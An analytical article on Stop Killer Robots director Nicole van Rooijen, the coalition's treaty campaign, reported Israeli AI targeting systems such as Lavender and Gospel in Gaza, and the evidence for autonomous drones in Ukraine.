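# Nicole van Rooijen and Stop Killer Robots on AI targeting in Gaza and drone autonomy in Ukraine

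## Who Nicole van Rooijen is and what her campaign asks for

Nicole van Rooijen is the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants states to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons. She took up the post in January 2025. By then journalists had reported that Israel's army was using artificial intelligence (AI) to generate lists of targets in Gaza, and Russia and Ukraine were both flying armed drones in large numbers, some with software that took over part of the pilot's work. The coalition cites both wars as evidence that new law is overdue, though neither is straightforward evidence. The best-known Israeli systems recommend targets and leave the strike to people, and it is often hard to establish how much a given drone in Ukraine does on its own.

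Van Rooijen came to the campaign from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war and works to protect people in conflicts. In *Real Stories*, a short profile on the Stop Killer Robots website, she says she spent more than 15 years there working to protect civilians, both in the field and in high-level negotiations. Her biography on the site's *About Us* page lists postings in Côte d'Ivoire, Colombia, Zimbabwe, Afghanistan, Gaza and Jordan, and then Geneva. Her last job at the ICRC was head of protection for Asia and the Pacific. Her Gaza posting gives her some standing to talk about the place, but nothing suggests that she saw the AI targeting first-hand.

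She gives moral reasons for joining the campaign. In the Stop Killer Robots profile, she says that autonomous weapons "cross such a fundamental ethical line" and that letting machines make life-or-death decisions would be "the end of our humanity". She demands that those who fight wars obey the law and use methods they can justify, but she does not argue for an end to war, which she expects to continue.

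### The coalition and its treaty

The Stop Killer Robots coalition formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. It now has more than 300 member organisations and academic partners in over 75 countries. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021, and Mines Action Canada handled its money and staffing until the coalition became an independent Swiss association in 2025. Several members are veterans of the campaigns behind the 1997 treaty against landmines and the 2008 treaty against cluster munitions. The coalition uses much the same method, building a stigma around a weapon and pressing governments for a binding ban. Van Rooijen runs strategy and operations, but she does not set the coalition's positions alone. Its main decision-making body is a steering committee of twelve organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Privacy International.

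Stop Killer Robots wants states to agree to a treaty with two parts. In a 2025 appeal, it called for a ban on systems that target people or that people cannot properly control, and for rules to keep all other systems under meaningful human control. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would probably fall under the rules, because it does not target people and its crew can know fairly well what it will shoot at. A drone that searched a street for people and attacked them would fall under the ban, however accurate it was.

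The campaign and its opponents disagree most on that last point. Lennon's 2025 article for UN News, *As AI evolves, pressure mounts to regulate ‘killer robots’*, sets out the usual case for autonomy, which is that soldiers misjudge, tire and act on emotion, while machines keep getting better at identifying threats. If that is right, it weakens any objection based on error rates, but not the claim that a machine cannot recognise the value of a human life and so should not end one. A reader who rejects that claim will find the ban on targeting people much harder to accept than the ban on uncontrollable systems.

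The case against uncontrollable systems depends on who can be held responsible for what they do. In Lennon's article, van Rooijen asked who would be responsible for a war crime, the manufacturer or the programmer. The campaign argues that an operator who cannot foresee what a weapon will do can neither prevent an unlawful strike nor fairly be blamed for it. This is its response to the objection that the commander who launches such a weapon is responsible, as with any other weapon. The argument seems persuasive for unpredictable systems but much less so for a simple one in a confined area, which is presumably why the coalition would regulate some systems rather than ban them all.

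Diplomats call this mixture of bans and rules a two-tiered approach. Van Rooijen told UN News (2025) that states were beginning to converge on it, which she called a "huge improvement". The ICRC, her former employer, recommends a very similar approach, with bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and regulation of the rest.

### What the terms mean

On 12 May 2025 van Rooijen addressed states at the UN in New York. The text of that speech, Stop Killer Robots' *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG’s report on Autonomous Weapons* (2025), defines an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The same definition underlies her June 2025 interview with CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, published as *Enabling machines to make life and death decisions is morally unjustifiable*.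 A person still switches the weapon on but no longer picks the particular target or the moment of the strike. Suppose a soldier sends a drone over twenty square kilometres of farmland to attack tanks. The soldier knows roughly what the drone will look for, but not which vehicle it will hit, when, or who will be standing next to it. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), such a weapon would fire without an operator's approval or review.

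The drone in this example finds its tank using a *target profile*, the set of sensor or data features that a system treats as marking a target. The tank's profile might be an outline and a heat signature. Profiles can also describe people. Stop Killer Robots' *Use of automated targeting system in Gaza*, a statement about an Israeli system called Gospel that recommends targets, raises the possibility of profiles built on ethnicity, gender, weight or the way a person walks.

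A *decision-support system* operates earlier. It analyses data and recommends targets or actions, and a person then decides whether to strike. A program that ranks buildings by how likely it is that fighters use them, and passes the ranking to an officer, is decision support regardless of how long the list is or how fast it grows. Mines Action Canada applies this distinction to Lavender, an Israeli system that rates people in Gaza as possible targets, and compares its role to that of an intelligence officer rather than a weapon's guidance system.

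A *loitering munition* is an explosive drone that waits over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. Examples in a list that Stop Killer Robots republished from the website Automated Decision Research include Russia's Lancet and KUB and Ukraine's Switchblade. The term describes how the weapon flies and attacks but does not specify who picks the target. A person may steer the drone by video the whole way, or software may do part of the work. With *terminal guidance*, a common arrangement, the operator chooses a target on the screen, such as a truck, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the radio link drops.

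The campaign judges all of these by one standard, *meaningful human control*, which requires that people understand, judge and be able to limit each use of force. An operator has a good claim to such control if they know what the munition will react to, have checked the area for civilians, and have limited where and for how long it can search. An officer who approves a name without knowing why the software produced it does not have a good claim, even though a human has formally made the decision. States have not agreed on the phrase. Human Rights Watch (2025) told a consultation in May 2025 that it welcomed discussion of a related one, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves more room to argue over how much control is enough.

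People can lose control of a system even while they are supervising it. This is usually called *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, drivers follow a navigation app down a closed road, and an analyst who has seen fifty recommendations turn out fine will check the fifty-first less carefully.

*Digital dehumanisation*, the campaign's own term, means reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them, as when software gives a man a score based on whom he messages and how often he moves house. Van Rooijen also applies the idea beyond the battlefield. Asked in the Stop Killer Robots profile which other forms worry her, she pointed to companies and governments that exploit personal data to control and manipulate people.

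Automation bias and digital dehumanisation can both arise without an autonomous weapon, from software that only makes suggestions. This is why the coalition, which began with autonomous weapons, has so much to say about Gaza. In 2025 it formally widened its mandate to cover decision-support systems as well.

### How one state can stop a treaty

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The CCW is a framework with five attached protocols that contain the rules on particular weapons, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could become a sixth. A group of government experts first works through the "rolling text", its chair's draft of possible elements of an instrument. The group then adopts a report by consensus, as it did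 in September 2026 according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). Member states consider that report and any proposals for new protocols at a Review Conference.

Under the consensus rule, a single state can stop a text by objecting. The prospect of an objection often weakens the text too, because the majority deletes words until the objector accepts the rest. States can also stall before discussion of the substance begins. Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament meetings, recalls governments refusing to confirm the rules of procedure and blocking observers. An argument for the rule is that a treaty the main military powers have accepted will probably constrain more weapons than one they have boycotted. But the talks began in 2014, and in 2025 van Rooijen told Lennon that states were "not anywhere close to negotiating a text", though she thought the rolling text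 "really quite promising". After the 2021 Review Conference, the coalition complained in a press release, which its member organisation UNA-UK republished, that a minority including the United States and Russia had used the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. At the next Review Conference, in November 2026, Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate".

### Who said what about the two wars

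Van Rooijen has said little in public about Gaza or Ukraine. CIVICUS introduces its interview with her by mentioning weapons with some autonomy "in conflicts from Gaza to Ukraine", but that wording is CIVICUS's. In her signed message in Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, she writes that weak oversight of these technologies is already contributing to "significant harm to civilians in ongoing conflicts". On 21 November 2026, as the Review Conference ended, she said that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was in use on the battlefield. She named no country in either statement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, quotes the second from a coalition press release, so colleagues may well have helped write it.

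Her other remarks are even more general. Her speech of 12 May 2025 mentions neither war. It condenses 29 submissions to the UN Secretary-General from the ICRC, campaigners, scientists, companies and others, and many of its arguments are therefore other people's. Lennon opens his article with Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson, but van Rooijen's comments in it are about accountability and the state of the talks. She also gave UN News an audio interview, *‘Political courage’ urgently needed to address ‘killer robots’* (2025), whose published summary covers autonomous weapons in general and the negotiations.

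Most of the detail comes from texts that the coalition issued under her leadership but others wrote or delivered. On the day of her speech, in a separate statement to the same UN meeting, Stop Killer Robots (2025) cited the reported use of weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy" in both Gaza and Ukraine. Yanitra Kumaraguru delivered the coalition's statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee that October (Stop Killer Robots, *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee*, 2025). In February 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) cited harm in the two wars as a reason for laws on military AI and not just guidelines.

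A joint statement of June 2026 went further and named three Israeli systems: Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy. According to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026), the signatories argued that keeping a "human in the loop" risks becoming a way of rubber-stamping killing at greater speed and scale. The coalition was one of more than a hundred signatories, according to the news site Spill, so there is little basis for attributing the wording to van Rooijen.

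The coalition has also changed how it describes the two wars. In May 2025 it spoke of Gaza and Ukraine together. By August 2026, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), it gave Ukraine as an example of a battlefield where autonomous weapons are in use and put Gaza under "Military AI more broadly". The later version fits the coalition's definitions better, since Lavender and Gospel recommend targets but don't fire weapons.

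Stop Killer Robots issued its best-known statements on Gospel and Lavender before van Rooijen's tenure. Neither statement is dated, but the news they respond to places them fairly closely. IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona, dates the investigative reporting on Israel's targeting systems to December 2023 and April 2024. The journalist Yuval Abraham published his account of Lavender on 3 April 2024, and the coalition responded at once, according to World Politics Review's *The Real ‘Killer Robots’ Are Already Here—and They’re Us* (2024). The Gospel statement must be the earlier one, because in Stop Killer Robots' *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* the coalition says it "continues" to find such reports deeply concerning and compares Lavender with Gospel. When van Rooijen arrived, about nine months after Abraham's report, the coalition had already conceded in both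 statements that neither system is an autonomous weapon.

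## Lavender and Gospel in Gaza: where decision support ends and autonomy begins

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, lists buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Both investigations relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military has published less about the systems, and it disputes much of the reporting.

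### From a score to a strike

Officers quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* said Gospel processes far more data than human analysts could and recommends sites to bomb, including the family homes of suspected fighters. A person looks at each target before the attack, though one former officer said this need not take long. The main attraction is speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day during the 2021 operation there.

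Lavender starts from people whom the military already regards as members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, writes that the software learns their features, such as communication patterns, and looks for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, and officers set the score at which someone becomes a potential target. Human Rights Watch believes that the method is "positive unlabeled learning", in which an algorithm learns from examples of one group, here suspected militants, and from people whose status is unknown, without any confirmed civilians.

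An officer then checked the name. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Other software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on the list and alerted a targeting officer when one of them seemed to be at home. That officer marked the house for bombing, and the air force struck it.

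In this account, software never releases a weapon. People also set the rules that strongly affected how many civilians died. Two of Abraham's sources said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative, and others said that it routinely bombed suspects at home because they were easier to find there. Under those rules, many relatives and neighbours would have died even if Lavender had been perfectly accurate. It is hard to say how much of the harm the software caused, and Human Rights Watch could not establish when and where the military used it.

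### What the reported figures amount to

Campaigners and journalists often repeat three figures from Abraham's article: 37,000 people marked, a 10% error rate and 20 seconds per check. If all 37,000 names were checked and a tenth were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The checks would have taken roughly 206 hours in total, or less than three days for ten officers working eight-hour shifts.

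This sum is only illustrative. The 37,000 is a peak, and the number changed whenever officers moved the threshold. Nobody has said that officers checked every name or that the air force attacked everyone on the list. The 20 seconds comes from one man's description of his own work. Meyer (2024), who retold the story for Fortune in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, noted that the magazine could not verify the officers' accounts.

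Lavender's 10% error rate comes from a manual check of several hundred names. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. If the sample was 300, the true rate could by chance alone be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or between 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names. The rate probably also rose when officers lowered the threshold. B. said they did so on days when they ran short of targets, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Stop Killer Robots' statement on Lavender loosely applies the 10% to the ranking of Gaza's general population, although the sample covered only people Lavender had already selected.

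What an officer checks seems to matter more than how long the check takes. An officer who listens for a man's voice will catch a woman on the list but miss a male civilian who once used a militant's phone, even if the check takes two minutes.

### The Israeli reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes the main points of this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it calls the claim that its tools select targets autonomously "completely false" (IDF, 2024). By its account, Gospel suggests structures, and an analyst must examine each suggestion independently. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm from that attack. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make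 someone a target. In its response to the Guardian, which also covered the Lavender story, the IDF went further and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

Both accounts could be largely true. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the military describes how the tools should work and the officers describe how colleagues used them under pressure. He points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second checks. He also calculates from the IDF's announcements that it nominated about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours of bombing, which he considers too many for a small legal staff to review properly. In a comment under the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that lawyers need not review every target and that Elliott trusted unnamed sources too readily.

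The 100 hours covered by Elliott's figure ended well before the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists, so the figure is evidence of haste but not of reliance on Lavender.

Elliott's reading does not resolve one contradiction. The IDF says it does not predict whether people are militants, but a tool that scores people on how likely they are to be militants is making that prediction. In a 2023 lecture, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold for attack. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. This makes the IDF's denial on this point hard to accept. The public evidence on how carefully officers checked the results consists of anonymous officers' accounts and the military's conflicting description of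 its own procedures. According to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

### Who presses the button and who judges

The coalition's classification does not depend on settling this dispute. In its Lavender statement, which predates van Rooijen's tenure, Stop Killer Robots calls the system a data processing tool and not an autonomous weapon, because a human makes and carries out the decision to strike separately. It takes the same view of Gospel. This test is formal and depends only on who takes the last step, so Lavender would not count as an autonomous weapon even if every allegation in Abraham's article were correct.

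But the coalition also says in the Lavender statement that the system shows the key problems of autonomous weapons: digital dehumanisation and the loss of meaningful human control. In the Gospel statement, Stop Killer Robots warns that operators may act on recommendations without understanding how the software produced them, and describes such tools as part of a trend towards autonomous weapons. Under this substantive test, someone must exercise judgement about the target, and an officer who only listens for a man's voice does not meet that requirement.

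Under van Rooijen's leadership, Stop Killer Robots has explained how it thinks decision-support systems relate to autonomous weapons. *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General*, its 2025 paper on military AI, makes the practical argument that a decision-support system could become a component of an autonomous weapon if someone connected it to a platform that strikes the targets on its list. It also makes the moral argument that strikes on machine-generated targets that a person has only nominally approved "do not sit far" from strikes by an autonomous weapon.

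The practical argument is plausible, because militaries are already combining stages of the process. Elliott discusses Fire Factory, an Israeli tool that, according to two Israeli academics, both develops targets and analyses which capabilities to use against them. He sees this as a warning sign, because intelligence and operations staff would normally check each other at that point. Cox replied that the two work closely together for good reason and that a wall between them would put more civilians at risk. Either way, a person still orders the attack, but there are fewer colleagues earlier in the process who might have noticed a mistake.

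The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 made the coalition more worried about the distinction, and in March it warned that the line was "getting very thin". Peter Asaro, the campaign's vice chair, told AFP, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2026), that the two countries had probably used AI to identify targets. He inferred this from the short planning phase and the large number of targets, which are suggestive but limited evidence. He saw the ethical and legal question as how far people were actually reviewing the listed targets, which was hard to answer at the time. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted reports that American forces were using an AI-enabled platform called Maven for targeting information, but said the details of its use were unclear.

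### Three ways to use the same list

Suppose software produces a list of 500 suspected fighters. An officer reads the intelligence behind each name, removes those for which it looks weak, and passes the rest to a commander, who decides on each strike. This is decision support under both the formal and the substantive test. If the officer instead spends 20 seconds on each name and checks only the person's sex, it is still decision support under the formal test but not under the substantive one.

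In the second case, the officer approves all 500 at once. Abraham's sources describe something close to this. One said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative when the number of attacks fell. The arrangement does not meet the campaign's definition of an autonomous weapon if an air crew still receives an order for each strike, but nobody has judged whether any particular person on the list is a lawful target. Approving a whole list this way is the clearest example of the nominal approval that worries the coalition.

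In the third case, the list goes straight to a drone, which searches an area and attacks when its sensors match someone on the list. A person switches the drone on, but the drone determines whom it attacks and when. This fits the campaign's definition of an autonomous weapon and closely resembles the example in its 2025 submission.

The tests can also conflict. If officers spent a week on each of five names before loading them into the drone, they would have thought far harder about whom to kill than the officer who approved 500 names in a moment, yet they would be the ones using an autonomous weapon. The campaign can reasonably answer that control includes the moment of attack, when the officers cannot know whether the drone has found the right man, or whether he is surrendering or standing beside his children. Still, the example shows that using an autonomous weapon does not necessarily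 involve less human judgement.

Each test also has a practical weakness. A military can satisfy the formal test by adding a button that someone must press to approve a strike. The substantive test can detect rubber-stamping, but outsiders can apply it only if they know what reviewers saw and how long they took, and in Gaza those facts are disputed. It makes some sense for the coalition to classify systems by the formal test and criticise their use by the substantive test, provided it makes clear which test it is applying.

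### "Identify, select, and engage"

The choice of test also affects the treaty talks. The 18 December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on LAWS, the CCW expert group, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Lavender does not fit because it is not integrated with a weapon and people carry out the attack.

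The drone in the third case probably fits, but the meaning of "identify" is open to argument. If it means recognising at the scene that someone matches the list, the drone does this itself. If it means establishing that a man is a fighter, a government could say that its analysts did so when they approved the list, and that the drone only selects and engages. On that reading the weapon would not qualify, because all three verbs have to apply. The expert group added that a system is not excluded merely because a human sets the parameters of the target. This supports including the drone, though a government might reply that a list of named individuals is more than a set of parameters. Human Rights Watch said in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that it was still concerned that "identify" could narrow the scope.

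The word "intervention" may leave a larger gap. The characterisation does not specify how much thought an intervention requires, so a government could argue that software and a drone separated by one human click are not an autonomous weapon. The draft does require "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but only for systems that count as autonomous weapons.

In September 2025, Elizabeth Minor, representing Stop Killer Robots, urged states to keep the characterisation broad and not to restrict it further (*Box I*, 2025). She called the draft's current wording sufficient and wanted states to leave any further work on a definition to treaty negotiations. She also repeated the coalition's recommendation to drop the word "lethal", because lethality is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it. She did not ask states to include decision-support systems in the characterisation,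 which is consistent with how the coalition classifies Lavender and Gospel.

### Which weapons in Gaza?

The coalition has not always kept to this classification. In May 2025, Stop Killer Robots referred to the reported use of "weapons systems with concerning levels of autonomy" in Gaza and Ukraine without naming any weapon. If its own earlier statements are right, Lavender and Gospel are not weapons, so it cannot have meant them.

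The phrase's earlier wording may explain the confusion. The coalition ended its Lavender statement, which discussed targeting tools, by citing the growing use of "systems with concerning levels of autonomy" as a reason for new law. A year later it repeated the phrase but added the word "weapons", which turned a defensible remark about Lavender into a factual claim about something else. This could be a drafting slip, or the coalition could have had other equipment in mind.

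Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (September 2025) cites reports that weapons with a worrying degree of autonomy are under development in both wars. It mentions AI decision support in Gaza separately, which suggests that the Gaza weapons are something else. But the coalition again did not name them, and it described them as under development, whereas in May it had spoken of use.

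Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests two candidates, the Israeli loitering munitions Harpy and SkyStriker. The organisation, a founding member of the coalition, sorts military AI into four functions and places both munitions under autonomy, beside Russian and Ukrainian systems. It places Lavender and Gospel under insight, which covers software that draws inferences from data, for example to classify people. Fire Factory comes under decision-making, which covers recommending courses of action, and the fourth function, management, includes coordinating drone swarms. But Human Rights Watch does not say that Israel used Harpy or SkyStriker in Gaza. The May 2025 claim about Gaza remains unsupported without a named weapon and a documented attack, whereas the claim about Ukraine at least refers to drones that people can identify and examine.

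### The case for treating decision support separately

Brianna Rosen of Oxford University is among the scholars who think the long debate over killer robots drew attention away from the problem that Gaza exposed. In an interview published as Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*, she said the debate had focused on "the wrong question". She fears that civilians die in large numbers even with a human fully in the loop, because the review is perfunctory. She adds that Israel ran out of known military targets in earlier campaigns, which limited the bombing. Software that can always supply another name removes that limit, even if a person approves each name.

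Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law whose work the Asser Institute (2024) summarises, argues that decision-support systems are technically different from autonomous weapons and that experts have neglected the engineers who build them. Those engineers help determine who counts as a Hamas operative and which data the software learns from. Abraham's reporting supports this. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said that they included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry in the training data, which made the software more likely to pick out civilians. The data scientists had therefore made an important part of the decision before an officer saw the name, and a slower review might not have revealed it.

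Human Rights Watch raises this concern in legal terms in its 2026 briefing on military AI. The laws of war require attackers to judge whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. An officer who cannot see that an inference is unreliable is making those judgments on information that may be false. Human Rights Watch also argues that a military that chooses a faster method cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

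These problems need different safeguards from those for a drone. Under the rolling text, states would limit where an autonomous weapon operates, for how long and how many times it may attack, and would require a way to deactivate it. Such limits do little about a person wrongly listed in a database. To address that, a military would need to test the software on people whose status it has established independently, record why each name is on the list, and cap the number of targets at what its analysts can properly examine. Some measures would help with both, such as the steps against automation bias and biased data already in the rolling text. The coalition regards decision support and autonomous weapons as parts of "the same concerning picture", but it accepted in its 2025 submission that rules written for the weapons would need adapting to apply to the software.

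## Drones in Ukraine: how much autonomy is there?

The drones the coalition discusses in Ukraine are weapons, so its definition of an autonomous weapon applies directly. It is hard to tell which drones meet that definition, because one that a pilot steers by video and one that picks its own target can look the same from outside and may carry the same computer.

### How the coalition's wording hardened

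In September 2024, a few months before van Rooijen took over, the campaign described autonomous weapons as an "increasingly realistic" threat, according to AOL's *Threat of 'killer robots' in Ukraine increasingly realistic, warns expert*. In 2025 it spoke of the reported use of weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy", and later of weapons under development. The August 2026 briefing by Stop Killer Robots states without qualification that autonomous weapons "are now being deployed to the battlefield, for example in Ukraine". It is more cautious about Gaza and Iran, which it mentions under military AI more broadly, saying that reports have linked such AI to serious harm to civilians.

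The briefing is unsigned and lists Elizabeth Minor, the head of policy, as its contact. The closest van Rooijen has come to the same claim is in her message in the coalition's 2025 annual report, where she writes that what once felt like a distant dystopia has become "a present-day reality". She also notes there that an autonomous weapon still has no agreed definition, so whether these weapons have arrived depends partly on whose definition is used. Press reports can mix her statements with their own. Common Dreams' *Experts Warn Window for International Regulation on Killer Robots Is 'Rapidly Shrinking'* quotes her May 2025 call for a treaty, then adds its own statement that autonomous weapons are already in use in Ukraine.

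Her former employer was more careful than the coalition that August. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously, which implies that it had not happened yet. Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, noted that neither organisation had confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. The coalition's claim and the joint warning could both be true, since a drone that hunts tanks by itself would be an autonomous weapon that doesn't target humans. Still, the coalition stated as fact something that neither organisation had confirmed, though both had people in Ukraine.

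### Why jamming favours autonomy

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. Both armies jam these links, as well as the satellite signals that drones use to navigate. Jamming the link does not stop a drone that can finish its attack without one, so better jamming on one side makes on-board software more valuable to the other.

Terminal guidance is a modest form of autonomy. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot flew it towards an old car on a dirt road and selected the car on his monitor. When a red flash showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. Its computer takes over for about the last 500 metres, using a neural network trained on combat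 footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The head of the test team told NPR that humans select the target.

Software can also take over earlier in the flight. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* outlines a drone that ignores jamming by comparing the ground below with stored terrain data and then finds shapes that probably match enemy equipment. A person still chooses the target if the drone sends the match to a pilot for approval, but the drone chooses it if it attacks without that approval.

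That last step may need very little new equipment. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that simple image-recognition tools can let a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one without a human. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), made a similar point to Nover for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. She said engineers can put a chip that recognises targets and a chip that flies the drone on the same aircraft, which could then attack by itself if its users let it.

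Autonomy is hard to prove from wreckage. In an article about a Ukrainian intelligence database of foreign parts in Russian weapons, DroneXL (2026) reports that an upgraded Shahed, a long-range attack drone, contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin AI computer. The find shows that the drone could process images on board, but not whether the computer chose a target, steered towards one that a person had chosen, or just helped the drone navigate.

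### What the evidence supports

The August briefing cites one source for its sentence on Ukraine, a New York Times Magazine article of 31 December 2025 on AI drones in the war. The briefing itself identifies no weapon, unit or attack. The coalition relies here on journalism rather than its own investigation, which is common in short advocacy papers but weak support for such an unqualified claim.

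Human Rights Watch's June 2026 briefing on military AI gives Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet as examples of autonomous weapons that use AI in critical functions. Both drones have flown in the war, but the briefing, whose subject was not autonomous weapons, describes no strike in which either drone selected its own target. The claim that they have attacked without an operator choosing the target is an inference from what they can reportedly do.

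A May 2025 Reuters report, carried by KSL as *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*, said that Russia had deployed some 3,000 of its Veter drones to Ukraine and that they could detect and engage targets autonomously. Reuters took the figure from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, not from Automated Decision Research, the coalition's monitoring arm. The figure doesn't show how often, if ever, a Veter has chosen its own target.

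Many drones can work in more than one way, so the fact that a drone can operate autonomously proves little about how it was used. Unmanned Airspace's *Russia’s Veter-PRO “develops new automated targeting C-UAS intercept drone”* relays a Russian news report that an operator can fly the Veter-PRO, an interceptor for shooting down other drones, manually or let it target by itself. This is promotional material about a different aircraft, but it shows how one model can be remotely piloted on one flight and autonomous on another.

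Ukrainian military intelligence made a similar claim in June 2025 about the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, saying it could use AI to navigate and strike targets. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated this as unconfirmed, which is reasonable because the information came from one side's intelligence service.

The most specific account of autonomous killing comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a Ukrainian unit launched ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and the drones searched for targets and attacked without any human input. Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication* adds that they flew three to five kilometres to a chosen section of the front and sent back no video.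 Operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

If this account is accurate, Ukraine has used an autonomous weapon against people. But Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, Kyiv has not confirmed it, and he says his side never used the method more widely. He is therefore describing a trial that took place two years before the coalition wrote that such weapons were "now" being deployed.

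Ukraine's rules are also unclear. According to Small Wars Journal, the country prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. Read literally, this would outlaw the terminal guidance that dozens of its units use. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which fits the practice better. It adds that officials were discussing with defence companies how to loosen the rule. In early 2025 Bondar said that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, so the ban may be recent or may be a policy without the force of law.

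### The case that people are still in charge

Bondar told Nover that full autonomy was "really far" from the front line. Navigation and target recognition worked without a pilot, but soldiers kept a human in the loop because the software made too many mistakes. The software once classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but those who saw the error concluded that they could not leave the decision to a machine.

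She attributed the restraint to safety rather than ethics. An army that keeps a pilot because the software is unreliable loses that reason once the software improves. A later paper from her think tank, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes Russia as "incrementally moving toward autonomous decisionmaking".

The Snake Island Institute agreed with her in August 2025, writing that both countries' systems remained "primarily operator-driven" despite Russian claims of full autonomy. The evidence for 2026 is more mixed. A photo caption in The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) says that battlefield robots in Ukraine "remain firmly under human control", but it is about ground robots, which Keaten reports mostly carry supplies and evacuate people. In the Associated Press's *Ukraine bets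 on battlefield AI*, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy described a successful attack without any human soldiers, but the attack was not necessarily autonomous, since operators can drive robots from a distance.

UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a Ukrainian article from September 2026 on drones and missiles, is more relevant. It concludes that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. Even this does not refute the coalition, because the sceptics are describing what most drones do, and the coalition's statement requires only some real deployments to be true.

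### The strikes on Kyiv in December 2026

The best recent evidence for the coalition comes from Russian attacks on Kyiv more than three months after its briefing. On 2 December, 29 jet-powered drones attacked the city and its suburbs, killing nine people and injuring 47. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), the presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said Ukraine had blocked the drones' satellite navigation and radio control. A Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out. This time, he said, the drones followed a different algorithm, relying on their own guidance systems and striking more or less anywhere.

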